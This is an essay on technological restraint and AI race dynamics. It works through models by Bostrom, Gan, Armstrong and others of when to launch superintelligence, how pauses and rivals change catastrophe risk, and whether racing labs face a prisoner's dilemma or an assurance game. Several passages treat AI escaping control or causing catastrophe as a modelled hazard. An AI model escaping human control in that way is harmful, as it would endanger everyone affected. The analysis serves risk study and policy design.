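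Genetically modified crops are the clearest case of forgone profit. Farmers in most of the European Union have grown almost none, while farmers in the Americas have planted them on a huge scale since the 1990s. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies and found that farmers who adopted the crops earned 68 percent more profit on average. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers probably gave up less than that. Their restraint didn't stop the technology, because other countries grew the crops, and Europe imported some of the harvest as animal feed.

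Of these three technologies, the one with the clearest profits went ahead elsewhere, and the one that nearly everybody avoided offered little reward for decades. Three examples are too few to show that restraint works only when it requires no sacrifice, and countries such as Sweden gave up a weapon that would have had real military value. But Grace's list is better evidence that societies can slow a technology down than that they can all forgo a large and immediate advantage.

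### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Predictions that a rival will build something can also change what the rival does. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had really ended the American programme. They thought they were in a race, and they continued the Soviet programme after the American one had ended.

In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had no more than a couple of dozen. The United States still built about a thousand. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known the Soviet Union's plans, and that the later Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

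Many technologies are not worth racing to develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that the pioneers of electricity, cars and computers got rich without giving their countries lasting dominance, and that every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a state either had one or didn't, whereas a country with slightly worse aircraft still has an air force. If governments wrongly believe they are in a race for an ordinary technology, each may speed up because it expects the others to, and the capability will arrive sooner than if they had all expected to catch up later.

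A leader's success also helps its followers get a capability sooner, by showing that it can be built. Suppose a weapons programme costs $2 billion and would be worth $5 billion to a government if it worked. If officials give it a 30 percent chance, its expected value is $1.5 billion, which is less than it costs, so they should not start. Once a rival has tested the weapon, they might put the chance at 90 percent. The expected value is then $4.5 billion, and the programme looks well worth its cost. Fear of the rival, which this calculation leaves out, would give them another reason to start.

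Soviet leaders were well informed about the American atomic project, and their spies had told them a good deal about how to make a bomb. But they felt no urgency to speed up their own project even when the Americans were about to test a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), which draws on the historian David Holloway. Stalin ordered a crash programme immediately after the Americans used the bomb on Japan, and Kurchatov could then have anything he asked for.

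When researchers can't see one another's work, their research topics also tend to diverge. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Citations of the other side's work fell by 85 percent as a share of the total, and the topics the two sides published on grew less alike each year of the war. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in the United States who might have helped, before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Clancy is unsure how far to generalise from this, since the most important results may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway.

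So in the two-firm example, if A stopped early enough and kept what it had learned to itself, B might decide the project was not worth the money, rather than just finish it later.

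## What does delay buy if the capability arrives in the end?

Even if B never builds anything, A still has to decide when to go ahead. Suppose one government controls all work on a capability and can choose any launch date. Launching would be dangerous, but if the launch went well, the capability would protect people from other dangers. While the government waits, researchers can make the launch safer, but the other dangers remain.

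### When to stop waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a minimal model of this choice that Damon Binder published in 2021. Binder was writing about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, but the reasoning applies to any single risky step that would end a longer-lasting danger. A version of the model follows.

Let *m* be the background hazard, the chance per year that some other disaster destroys humanity. Let *P*(*t*) be the chance that a launch after *t* years destroys it. Safety research reduces that chance at a steady rate *k*, so *P*(*t*) = *P*₀ exp(−*kt*), where *P*₀ is the chance today. Humanity comes through if it survives until the launch and then survives the launch itself, which has probability

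exp(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*(*t*))

Waiting makes the launch safer, which adds *kP* a year to the chance of success. It also costs *m*(1 − *P*) a year, because another disaster may come before a launch that would have gone well. The government should therefore wait while *kP* is the larger of the two and launch when they are equal, which happens when

*P* = *m* / (*k* + *m*)

Suppose the background hazard is 0.2 percent a year, the launch risk is 20 percent today, and research reduces the launch risk at a rate of 10 percent a year. The government should then launch when the risk has fallen to about 2 percent, which takes about 23 years. This gives humanity about a 94 percent chance of surviving, compared with 80 percent if the launch happens today. Most of the improvement comes early, as launching after ten years would give a 91 percent chance. Nobody knows the true value of any of these inputs.

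The starting risk affects how long the government should wait, but not the level of risk at which it should launch. If that risk were 50 percent instead of 20, the government would wait 32 years and still launch at 2 percent. If research achieves nothing, so that *k* is zero, the formula gives a threshold of 100 percent, and the government should launch at once however dangerous that is. This odd result depends on the background hazard never falling. A constant hazard, however small, eventually destroys everyone, so launching is better than waiting if it has any chance of ending the hazard.

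The background hazard therefore matters as much as the danger of the launch. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligence would carry a 50 percent risk if someone built it that year, and that each year of safety research would remove about one percentage point. He compared this with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that all natural threats together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending humanity's prospects. A year's delay would add only 0.0001 percent of natural risk, so if nature were the only other danger, humanity could reasonably wait until the launch was almost perfectly safe. Waiting is dangerous mainly because of other human inventions, such as engineered diseases.

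### Bostrom's surgical patient

Bostrom uses nearly the same mathematics, but his background hazard, *m*, is an ordinary person's chance of dying from any cause, mostly disease and old age. For someone with 40 years left on average, this is 2.5 percent a year, more than twelve times the 0.2 percent in the illustration. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is eight months instead of 23 years. Two people who agree about everything to do with AI could still disagree by more than two decades about when to launch it, because they are trying to prevent different things.

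Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, where it is safe not to play. Without surgery, a patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day. The operation carries a much larger chance of death, but adds years of life if it succeeds. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence under good control could cure diseases and reverse ageing. A patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but can't wait indefinitely because the disease may kill them first.

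He also considers a simpler choice, between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because new medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

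This threshold depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 percent. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the new medicine, and that a person's 1,300th year is worth as much as next year. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Then killing 97 people in every 100 for certain so that the other three could live for 1,400 years would count as a slight improvement, since it would replace 4,000 years of life with 4,200. Few people would accept that, so the 97 percent figure is better evidence of where adding up years of life can lead than of how much risk humanity should take.

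In his model, when the launch date is open, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are a person's yearly hazard of death before and after a successful launch. The table shows some of the resulting waits.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
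| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

An early launch is better when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the risk falls by 0.1 percent a year, ten years of waiting reduces it only from 20 percent to 19.8 percent, and about a fifth of the people now alive die in the meantime. If it falls by 90 percent a year, it is down to 2 percent after one year, and waiting longer gains little. Long waits make sense only when research is fast enough to reduce the risk substantially but too slow to finish soon.

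The launch may still be very dangerous after the wait. In one version of the model, Bostrom gives less weight to distant years, assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, and adds some aversion to risk. If the danger starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the launch still has about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

### A short pause near the end

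Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once somebody has built a superintelligence, or a system close to one, and to slow down later. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems. Afterwards, they can test that system before anyone puts it to wide use, and it can help with their work. He supposes that the risk then falls at 70 percent a year for three or four months, at 25 percent a year for the year after that, then at 5 or 10 percent a year, and eventually at 2 percent. At these rates, the risk nearly halves in the first 1.3 years. If it then falls at 5 percent a year, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left.

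He therefore favours getting to the system quickly and pausing before its full release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk is 50 percent. The best plan would be to get the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before full release.

The lengths of these pauses depend heavily on the schedule he assumed. Most are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumed progress slows down. The claim that a year at the end is worth more than a year at the beginning is more robust, because it requires only that researchers learn faster from the real system than from its predecessors and that the real system does no harm while they study it.

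Bostrom also considers tests that give some evidence of how dangerous the system is. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. In one of his scenarios, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and in another it lengthens the wait from 3.9 years to about 5. Testing only helps if the people in charge would delay the launch after a failed test.

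### Whose deaths count?

Bostrom's calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover only people who are alive now, a limit he states in the subtitle. He left future generations for later work, and in the paper's online discussion he said that counting only present people was not the moral view he would endorse all things considered. For someone who gives future people equal weight, the right wait is much longer, because ordinary deaths, though terrible, do not end the human future, and the hazard that matters is the chance of a disaster that does. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they made such a disaster less likely.

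A reader in the same discussion recalculated the wait, supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years, while life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. The method is crude, as the reader admitted, but it suggests that the case for hurrying fails if people care even moderately about future generations.

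Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to much more than Bostrom's omission of future generations. He thinks most people would not accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others and finds that it roughly cancels out, because the old care about the young and the young care about the old. Haggstrom points out that this argument works only for people who already exist.

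Haggstrom is also troubled that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a heart patient decides only for himself, while a launch would affect eight billion people, most of them not seriously ill. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier date than young and comfortable ones. In his formula, with the same 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, someone with 60 years left should want to wait four years, while someone with six years left should accept a risk of up to 61 percent today.

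Counting future generations equally also faces serious objections. At current rates, about 1.4 billion people would die during the 23-year wait in the first illustration. Superintelligence might have saved many of them, and it is hard to tell a dying person that the interests of people who may never exist come first. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant argued that few people value future generations equally, since they have fewer and fewer children and keep burning fossil fuels. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and much longer for nuclear waste. People also disagree about what extinction would destroy. If the AI systems that replaced humanity had lives as valuable as ours, an impartial utilitarian would have much less reason to delay, but nobody knows whether their lives would be that valuable.

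The two views would differ less if fewer people died of other causes. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, with a launch risk of 50 percent, the best late pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if medicine first reduces everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Some readers complained that he never estimated how likely such medicine is without superintelligence. He agreed in the discussion that progress on ageing would be a good way to make a longer wait tolerable.

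### Danger per month and danger per step

In most versions of Bostrom's model, the finished system is harmless until its launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) instead considers a laboratory whose systems are dangerous throughout development. It uses Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is danger that builds up for as long as a situation lasts, such as the danger that an AI system already in use escapes control. Step hazard is danger that comes from making a change, such as training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet.

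Suppose a laboratory has ten steps to go. Each step adds 0.01 to the total hazard, and each month adds 0.005. At one step a month, the total is 0.15, which is a 14 percent chance of catastrophe. If the laboratory takes two months over each step but doesn't use the extra time to make anything safer, the steps add the same hazard and the months add twice as much, so the total rises to 0.20 and the chance of catastrophe to 18 percent.

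Gan adds a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, that protects against both kinds of danger:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × exp(−*S*)

Speed here means steps per month. Increasing *S* by about 0.69 halves the danger, and the protection carries over to stronger systems. The main unknown is how quickly research adds to *S*. Gan says that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, yet whoever sets a pause has to decide without knowing.

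On a fixed development path, the value of a month's pause is the knowledge it adds multiplied by all the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of keeping the laboratory's current system for that month. A pause is worth a lot at the beginning, when nearly all the hazard lies ahead and the current system is fairly safe. It is worth less near the end, because little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce and the current system is already dangerous.

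Gan used judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how a pause would change the risk of catastrophe between the time AI fully automates software engineering and the time it outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A pause with the usual amount of safety research lowers the total risk if it begins early but raises it if it begins after about month 16. If the laboratory pauses for a year at the start and moves its research computers to safety work, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15 percent.

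This differs from Bostrom's preference for a late pause because the two models make different assumptions about learning. In Gan's main scenario, research is equally productive at every stage, and old knowledge never goes out of date. When he assumed instead that research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of early knowledge is lost along the way, the best time to begin a pause moved to month nine. Starting then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. So the better time to pause depends on how much safety research on today's systems will still apply to much stronger ones, and on whether a laboratory can study a very dangerous system without being harmed by it.

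Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly danger and delay. In his scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even with every computer used for safety research. If total development can last no more than 30 months, no plan can keep both promises when safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumed. At 69 percent, he found a plan that keeps both. The laboratory spends a year entirely on safety, then uses an eighth of its computers to follow the original development path and the rest to continue safety research. Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent and customers get nothing for two and a half years.

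Gan himself says that these magnitudes are judgments, not estimates. He set his productivity figure, that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, so that a one-year pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40. The AI Futures Project had given the 40 percent for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed that this policy was equivalent to a one-year pause. Citing his scenario as evidence that a year's pause works would therefore be circular. The 75 percent is also much higher than the 5 to 10 percent that the median AI researcher gives in surveys Gan cites. The scenario is useful for finding out which beliefs would make an early or a late pause the better choice.

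### How a pause can backfire

Chip production can continue during a pause on developing stronger AI. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, and so quadruples in a year. He assumes that the fourfold increase doubles the speed of research, so the laboratory can make up part of the lost time.

This catch-up can reduce the danger because the laboratory spends fewer months in each of the later, more dangerous stages. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start, while the system is still fairly safe, lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety. The same pause does more harm than good if it begins after about month 13.

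However, this result assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. A rushed step may well be worse, because researchers have less time to notice and correct problems. People who worry about this call the unused computing power an overhang. McAleese listed it in 2022 as something that could make AI more dangerous.

Suppose the remaining steps carry a total hazard of 0.10 at the old speed, and that working twice as fast after the pause doubles the danger of each step. The total is then 0.20 before counting any new safety knowledge. A year of research at Gan's assumed productivity would remove nearly two thirds of that, leaving about 0.07, so the pause would still have helped. If research were half as productive, about 0.12 would remain, and the laboratory would have done better not to pause.

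The remedy is to control the speed after the pause as well. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that has paused for a year needs only an eighth of its computers to follow its original schedule, instead of half. If a rule holds it to that schedule, it can use the rest for safety research or for customers, and the overhang does no damage. An overhang is more dangerous when the pause ends suddenly and everyone can use everything they have saved up. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to somewhat weaker systems. In an extreme case, chips could improve so much that dangerous AI would run on ordinary home computers, where no government could control it.

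Some of Bostrom's other worries apply even without a rival. If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse to pause again when it would help more. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because the people in charge might keep finding reasons to postpone the launch. Neither problem appears in a model where the decision-maker picks the best date and keeps to it.

Apart from the catch-up effect, delay reduces the danger in these models only if somebody uses the time to make the capability safer. If research achieves nothing, each year of waiting in Binder's model only adds a year of background hazard. Under the same condition in Bostrom's model, the best choice is to launch at once or, if the risk is above 97 percent, never to launch. In Gan's scenario, a rule that slows development by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points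 if safety research does not work.

What a laboratory does during a pause can therefore matter as much as how long the pause lasts. Suppose it stops development for a year and uses all its computers to serve customers. Gan assumes that it still learns about safety from watching its systems in use, but at half the usual rate. On that assumption, 60 percent of the later danger remains. If the laboratory instead uses the computers that did the development work for safety research, 11 percent remains.

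## How does a rival change the value of waiting?

None of those models includes anyone who can cut the wait short, as a rival can. How much that matters depends on the value of waiting. Part of that value is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, worked out option value for irreversible choices.

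Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam worth $100 million. Next year a survey will show whether the untouched valley is worth $180 million or nothing, with equal odds. If the government has to decide today, it compares $100 million with an average of $90 million and builds the dam. If it waits, it will build only if the valley proves worthless, so it ends up with either $100 million or $180 million, an average of $140 million. Waiting is worth $40 million more than building today. Henry argued that planners who replace an uncertain figure with its average choose the irreversible option too often.

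Suppose another developer may flood the valley during the year and keep the proceeds. If the chance of this is *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × $140 million, which is more than $100 million as long as *q* is below about 29 percent. The rival reduces the value of the option to wait, but the government should hurry only if the rival is fairly likely to act.

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, and Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied the same idea to a firm that can invest whenever it likes. The cost of the project is fixed and its value drifts up and down. The textbook rule is to invest as soon as the value exceeds the cost. But the firm can't get its money back if the value then falls, so it should wait until the value reaches β/(β − 1) times the cost, where β is the positive solution of

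½σ²β(β − 1) + (*r* − δ)β − *r* = 0

*r* is the interest rate, δ is the yearly payout the firm misses by not owning the project, and σ is the volatility of the project's value. If interest and payout are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, β is 2, so the firm should invest only when the project is worth at least twice what it costs.

If a rival may take the whole opportunity at a rate λ, the last *r* in the equation becomes *r* + λ. If λ is 20 percent a year, so that the rival arrives after five years on average, β rises to 4 and the firm should invest once the project is worth 1.33 times its cost. For a project that costs $100 million and is currently worth exactly that, the right to wait is worth $25 million without the rival and about $10.5 million with it. Even if the rival arrives after one year on average, the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.15 times its cost.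 The formula assumes that the rival is equally likely to arrive whatever the project is worth. A rival watching the same market would tend to arrive just as the project became attractive, which makes waiting less valuable than the formula implies.

### The launch rule with a rival

An investor who loses a project to a rival gets nothing, but a rival's launch of a dangerous capability affects everyone and may go well. Suppose the earlier launch model, with background hazard *m*, launch risk *P* and safety progress *k*, also includes a rival that launches at a rate λ, with a risk *R* of destroying everyone. Suppose too that a successful launch by either side ends the background danger.

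Waiting still adds *kP* a year to the chance of success and still costs *m*(1 − *P*). It now also costs λ(*R* − *P*), because humanity may have to face the rival's risk instead of the government's own. The gains and costs are equal, and the government should launch, when

*P* = (*m* + λ*R*) / (*k* + *m* + λ)

With the earlier inputs, including a launch risk of 20 percent today, the best wait without a rival was 23 years. If a rival launches at a rate of 20 percent a year and its launch carries a 20 percent risk, the government should launch once its own risk falls to about 14 percent, which takes 3.6 years. If the rival's risk is 40 percent, that threshold rises to 27 percent. The government's risk is already lower than that, so it should launch today. The table gives the best wait for other rivals.

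| Rival's risk | Rival launches at 5% a year | At 20% a year | At 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years |
| 10% | 14.7 years | 10.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 20% | 9.3 years | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 40% | 3.2 years | No wait | No wait |

The government should wait longer against a fast but fairly careful rival than against a slow and reckless one. It should wait 8.4 years if the rival launches at 50 percent a year with a 10 percent risk, but only 3.2 years if the rival launches at 5 percent a year with a 40 percent risk.

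If the rival's risk always equals the government's own, because both use the same safety research, then λ(*R* − *P*) is zero and the best plan is the same as with no rival. The rival will almost certainly launch during the 23 years, and humanity's chance of surviving falls from 94 percent to about 86 percent, but the government could not raise that chance by hurrying. A rival therefore shortens the wait only to the extent that its version would be more dangerous than the government's. The government also has a reason to share its safety research with the rival, since sharing makes the rival's launch less dangerous and leaves more time to wait.

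The wait is only 3.6 years, even though that rival is no more dangerous than the government is today, because the government's risk falls during the wait and the rival's does not. A launch by the rival therefore becomes the more dangerous outcome. Waiting 3.6 years raises the chance of survival only from 80 percent to 82.5 percent, and there is about an even chance that the rival launches first. If the government ignored the rival and waited 23 years, the chance of survival would be 79 percent, slightly worse than if it launched today.

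People can also consider a rival's version worse for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose officials believe the rival's success would lead to a world only three quarters as good as their own success would. The formula then treats a rival's 20 percent risk as if it were 40 percent, and the best wait drops from 3.6 years to zero. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same reasoning, in which officials might tolerate a risk above 10 percent of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If the rival's officials think the same way, each side has a reason to launch immediately, although both would be safer if both waited.

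### Using up a lead

A constant rate λ suits a rival whose progress nobody can see. If A knows that B can't finish before year three, A can wait until just before then without B finishing first, so it can spend its one-year lead on safety. At the example's rate of safety research, that year would reduce a 20 percent risk only to 18 percent. Gan's scenarios assume much faster safety research, and one treats the rival simply as a limit of about a year on delay.

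Gan's paper on pause agreements also models the rival country. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries develop AI at full speed. The leader can stop for up to 12 months without the follower overtaking it. If it does so alone and uses the time for safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. If both countries stop for 12 months, it falls to 27 percent. The leader can therefore get nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause without anyone's agreement. It would need the follower to stop too for a longer pause, and a joint pause of two years lowers the chance to 7 percent.

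These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes. If each country's programme stays dangerous until that country finishes, the chance of catastrophe with the two-year joint pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent. So the value of the pause depends largely on whether the first country to succeed can protect the world from the second one's system, and nobody knows whether it can.

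A monthly risk limit on the leader's laboratories reduces the danger from those laboratories, but in this scenario it raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 97 percent. This is because the limit slows the leader mostly near the end, when systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. The leader can also pause for longer if it makes its work harder to copy. If the follower learns from the leader at half the assumed rate, it needs 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12, and the chance of catastrophe with the longest safe pause falls from 29 percent to 18 percent.

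### Why rivals hurry

So far λ and *R* have been fixed facts about the rival. But the rival is making the same calculation, and may hurry or cut corners because it expects its competitor to. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives an early model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and its level of precaution is the chance that its AI is safe. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

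They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is

1 − μ/(*en*)

or zero if μ is at least *en*. Suppose μ is 1, so that dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the widest possible gap in capability. With two teams that regard each other's success as no better than a disaster, the risk is 50 percent, and with five such teams it is 80. If the two teams are only half as hostile, the risk disappears. A small cut in precautions makes a team slightly more likely to win, and winning matters less to a team that doesn't much mind losing.

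More surprisingly, the risk in the model rises from 50 percent to 67 percent when two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then takes just enough risk to stop the other from competing, which is a lot when its lead is small. With a lead of 0.3 on this scale, it takes only 30 percent of full precautions. However, the model leaves out time. The teams choose their precautions once and can't pause, watch one another or make an agreement.

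*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to AGI, AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

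Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of bringing the winning firm $100 billion and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $200 billion. Winning then has an expected value of minus $20 billion, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while a rival continues still faces the 40 percent chance of disaster and has no chance of the prize, so dropping out has an expected value of minus $80 billion. A company leader in this position could sincerely ask for a rule that binds every firm and keep racing until one exists.

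Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the reasons for haste. In the paper, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to put into more capable AI. A disaster at any of them ruins all three, and a laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan calculates how much a further month of delay must reduce the total hazard to be worth accepting. Under a common rule that serves all three laboratories, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points, which only makes up for getting the profits a month later. For a laboratory in the race, it is 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points come from the laboratory counting only a third of the hazard it causes, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

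The common rule would stretch development from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6. If the rule can add no more than 12 months, perhaps because a foreign rival is about a year behind, the chance falls only to 47 percent. Gan set the strength of the contest to reproduce an assumed 18-month race, so the 7.5 shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race. It is not evidence that prizes drive real laboratories.

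The scenario also suggests that racing laboratories will offset part of any improvement in safety by speeding up. If safety research is 25 percent more productive, the risk at the original speed falls from 75 percent to 63 percent. But the laboratories then go faster because speed is less dangerous, and the risk ends at 66 percent. Adding competitors raises the risk, from 53 percent with two laboratories to 81 percent with four.

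In these models, more competitors usually mean more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners. The models differ on how rivals respond when one firm holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down if the firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, but in Gan's model they may speed up. Even when rivals in Gan's model slow down, they follow only partway, so one firm's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

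### Would each side stop if the other did?

Even if two rivals would both rather pause together than race, each might still advance if the other stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and end up worse off than if they had paused. In an assurance game, each side would rather pause if the other does, and advances only because it fears that the other will advance. Promises to pause don't work in a prisoner's dilemma unless somebody enforces them, but in an assurance game it may be enough for each side to convince the other that it will stop.

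Gan's model of two countries shows how these games differ. A country values survival at 1 and control of the technology at a further 4, and it expects half of that 4 if both countries pause or both advance. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from its payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. These values give a country the following payoffs:

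| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by advancing, whether the other pauses (3.2 versus 2.5) or advances (1.0 versus 0.6). If one country advancing alone carried the same 40 percent chance of catastrophe as both advancing, the payoff from advancing alone would fall from 3.2 to 2.2. That is less than the 2.5 from pausing together, so the game would become an assurance game. With Gan's other figures unchanged, this happens once a lone advance carries a risk above 34 percent.

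So the type of game depends on whether a side expects to be reasonably safe if it advances alone. If it thinks it could use its lead to be careful, it will be tempted to break an agreement. If the danger comes from the most advanced system, regardless of who builds it or how large their lead is, a side gains much less by breaking the agreement. In an assurance game, a firm can also truthfully say that it would stop if its rival did, which is what Parfit's exception requires.

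Even then, each side needs to trust the other a good deal. In the second version of Gan's game, a country that pauses while its rival advances gets only 0.4, so it does better by pausing only if it thinks the rival is more than two thirds likely to pause as well. Two countries that would both keep an agreement may still race because each is only 60 percent sure that the other will pause.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the same distinction in a model of two firms. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further development, a firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is comparatively high, the firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed,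 but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If both men meant what they said, their companies are in an assurance game, although such statements don't commit either of them to a pause.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about countries. When the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risk of haste, both countries accelerate. When the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Their model assumes that exactly one country will certainly develop AGI. The countries can choose only how carefully to develop it, so the model can't show whether they could agree not to build it.

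In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can at any moment change how fast they advance their capabilities, from a standstill to a full speed of 1. Safety improves at a constant speed, *g*, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it by β. A firm that keeps level with safety goes 1 − *g* slower than full speed. This lowers its profit growth by (1 − *g*)α if it slows down alone, but by only (1 − *g*)(α − β) if its rival does the same.

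If the hazard from racing is below the smaller of those two amounts, racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint is not. If the hazard is between them, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is above the larger amount, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

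Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and safety moves at half of full speed. The dividing lines are then 0.5 and 1, so with a constant hazard of 0.6 the firms could end up either racing or holding back. If safety moved at nine tenths of full speed, the lines would be 0.1 and 0.2, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at the same hazard. Faster safety research helps because firms give up less speed to stay level with it. This result is more hopeful than Gan's, where laboratories responded to safer technology by speeding up. But if safety is already far behind, the leader races anyway, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long.

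### Knowing whether the other side has stopped

Restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide their progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that breaks away in secret builds a lead before its rival can react, and keeps it afterwards. When the hazard is between the two dividing lines and never rises above the larger one, the firms can hold back together only if new capabilities become visible soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators see their unreleased systems.

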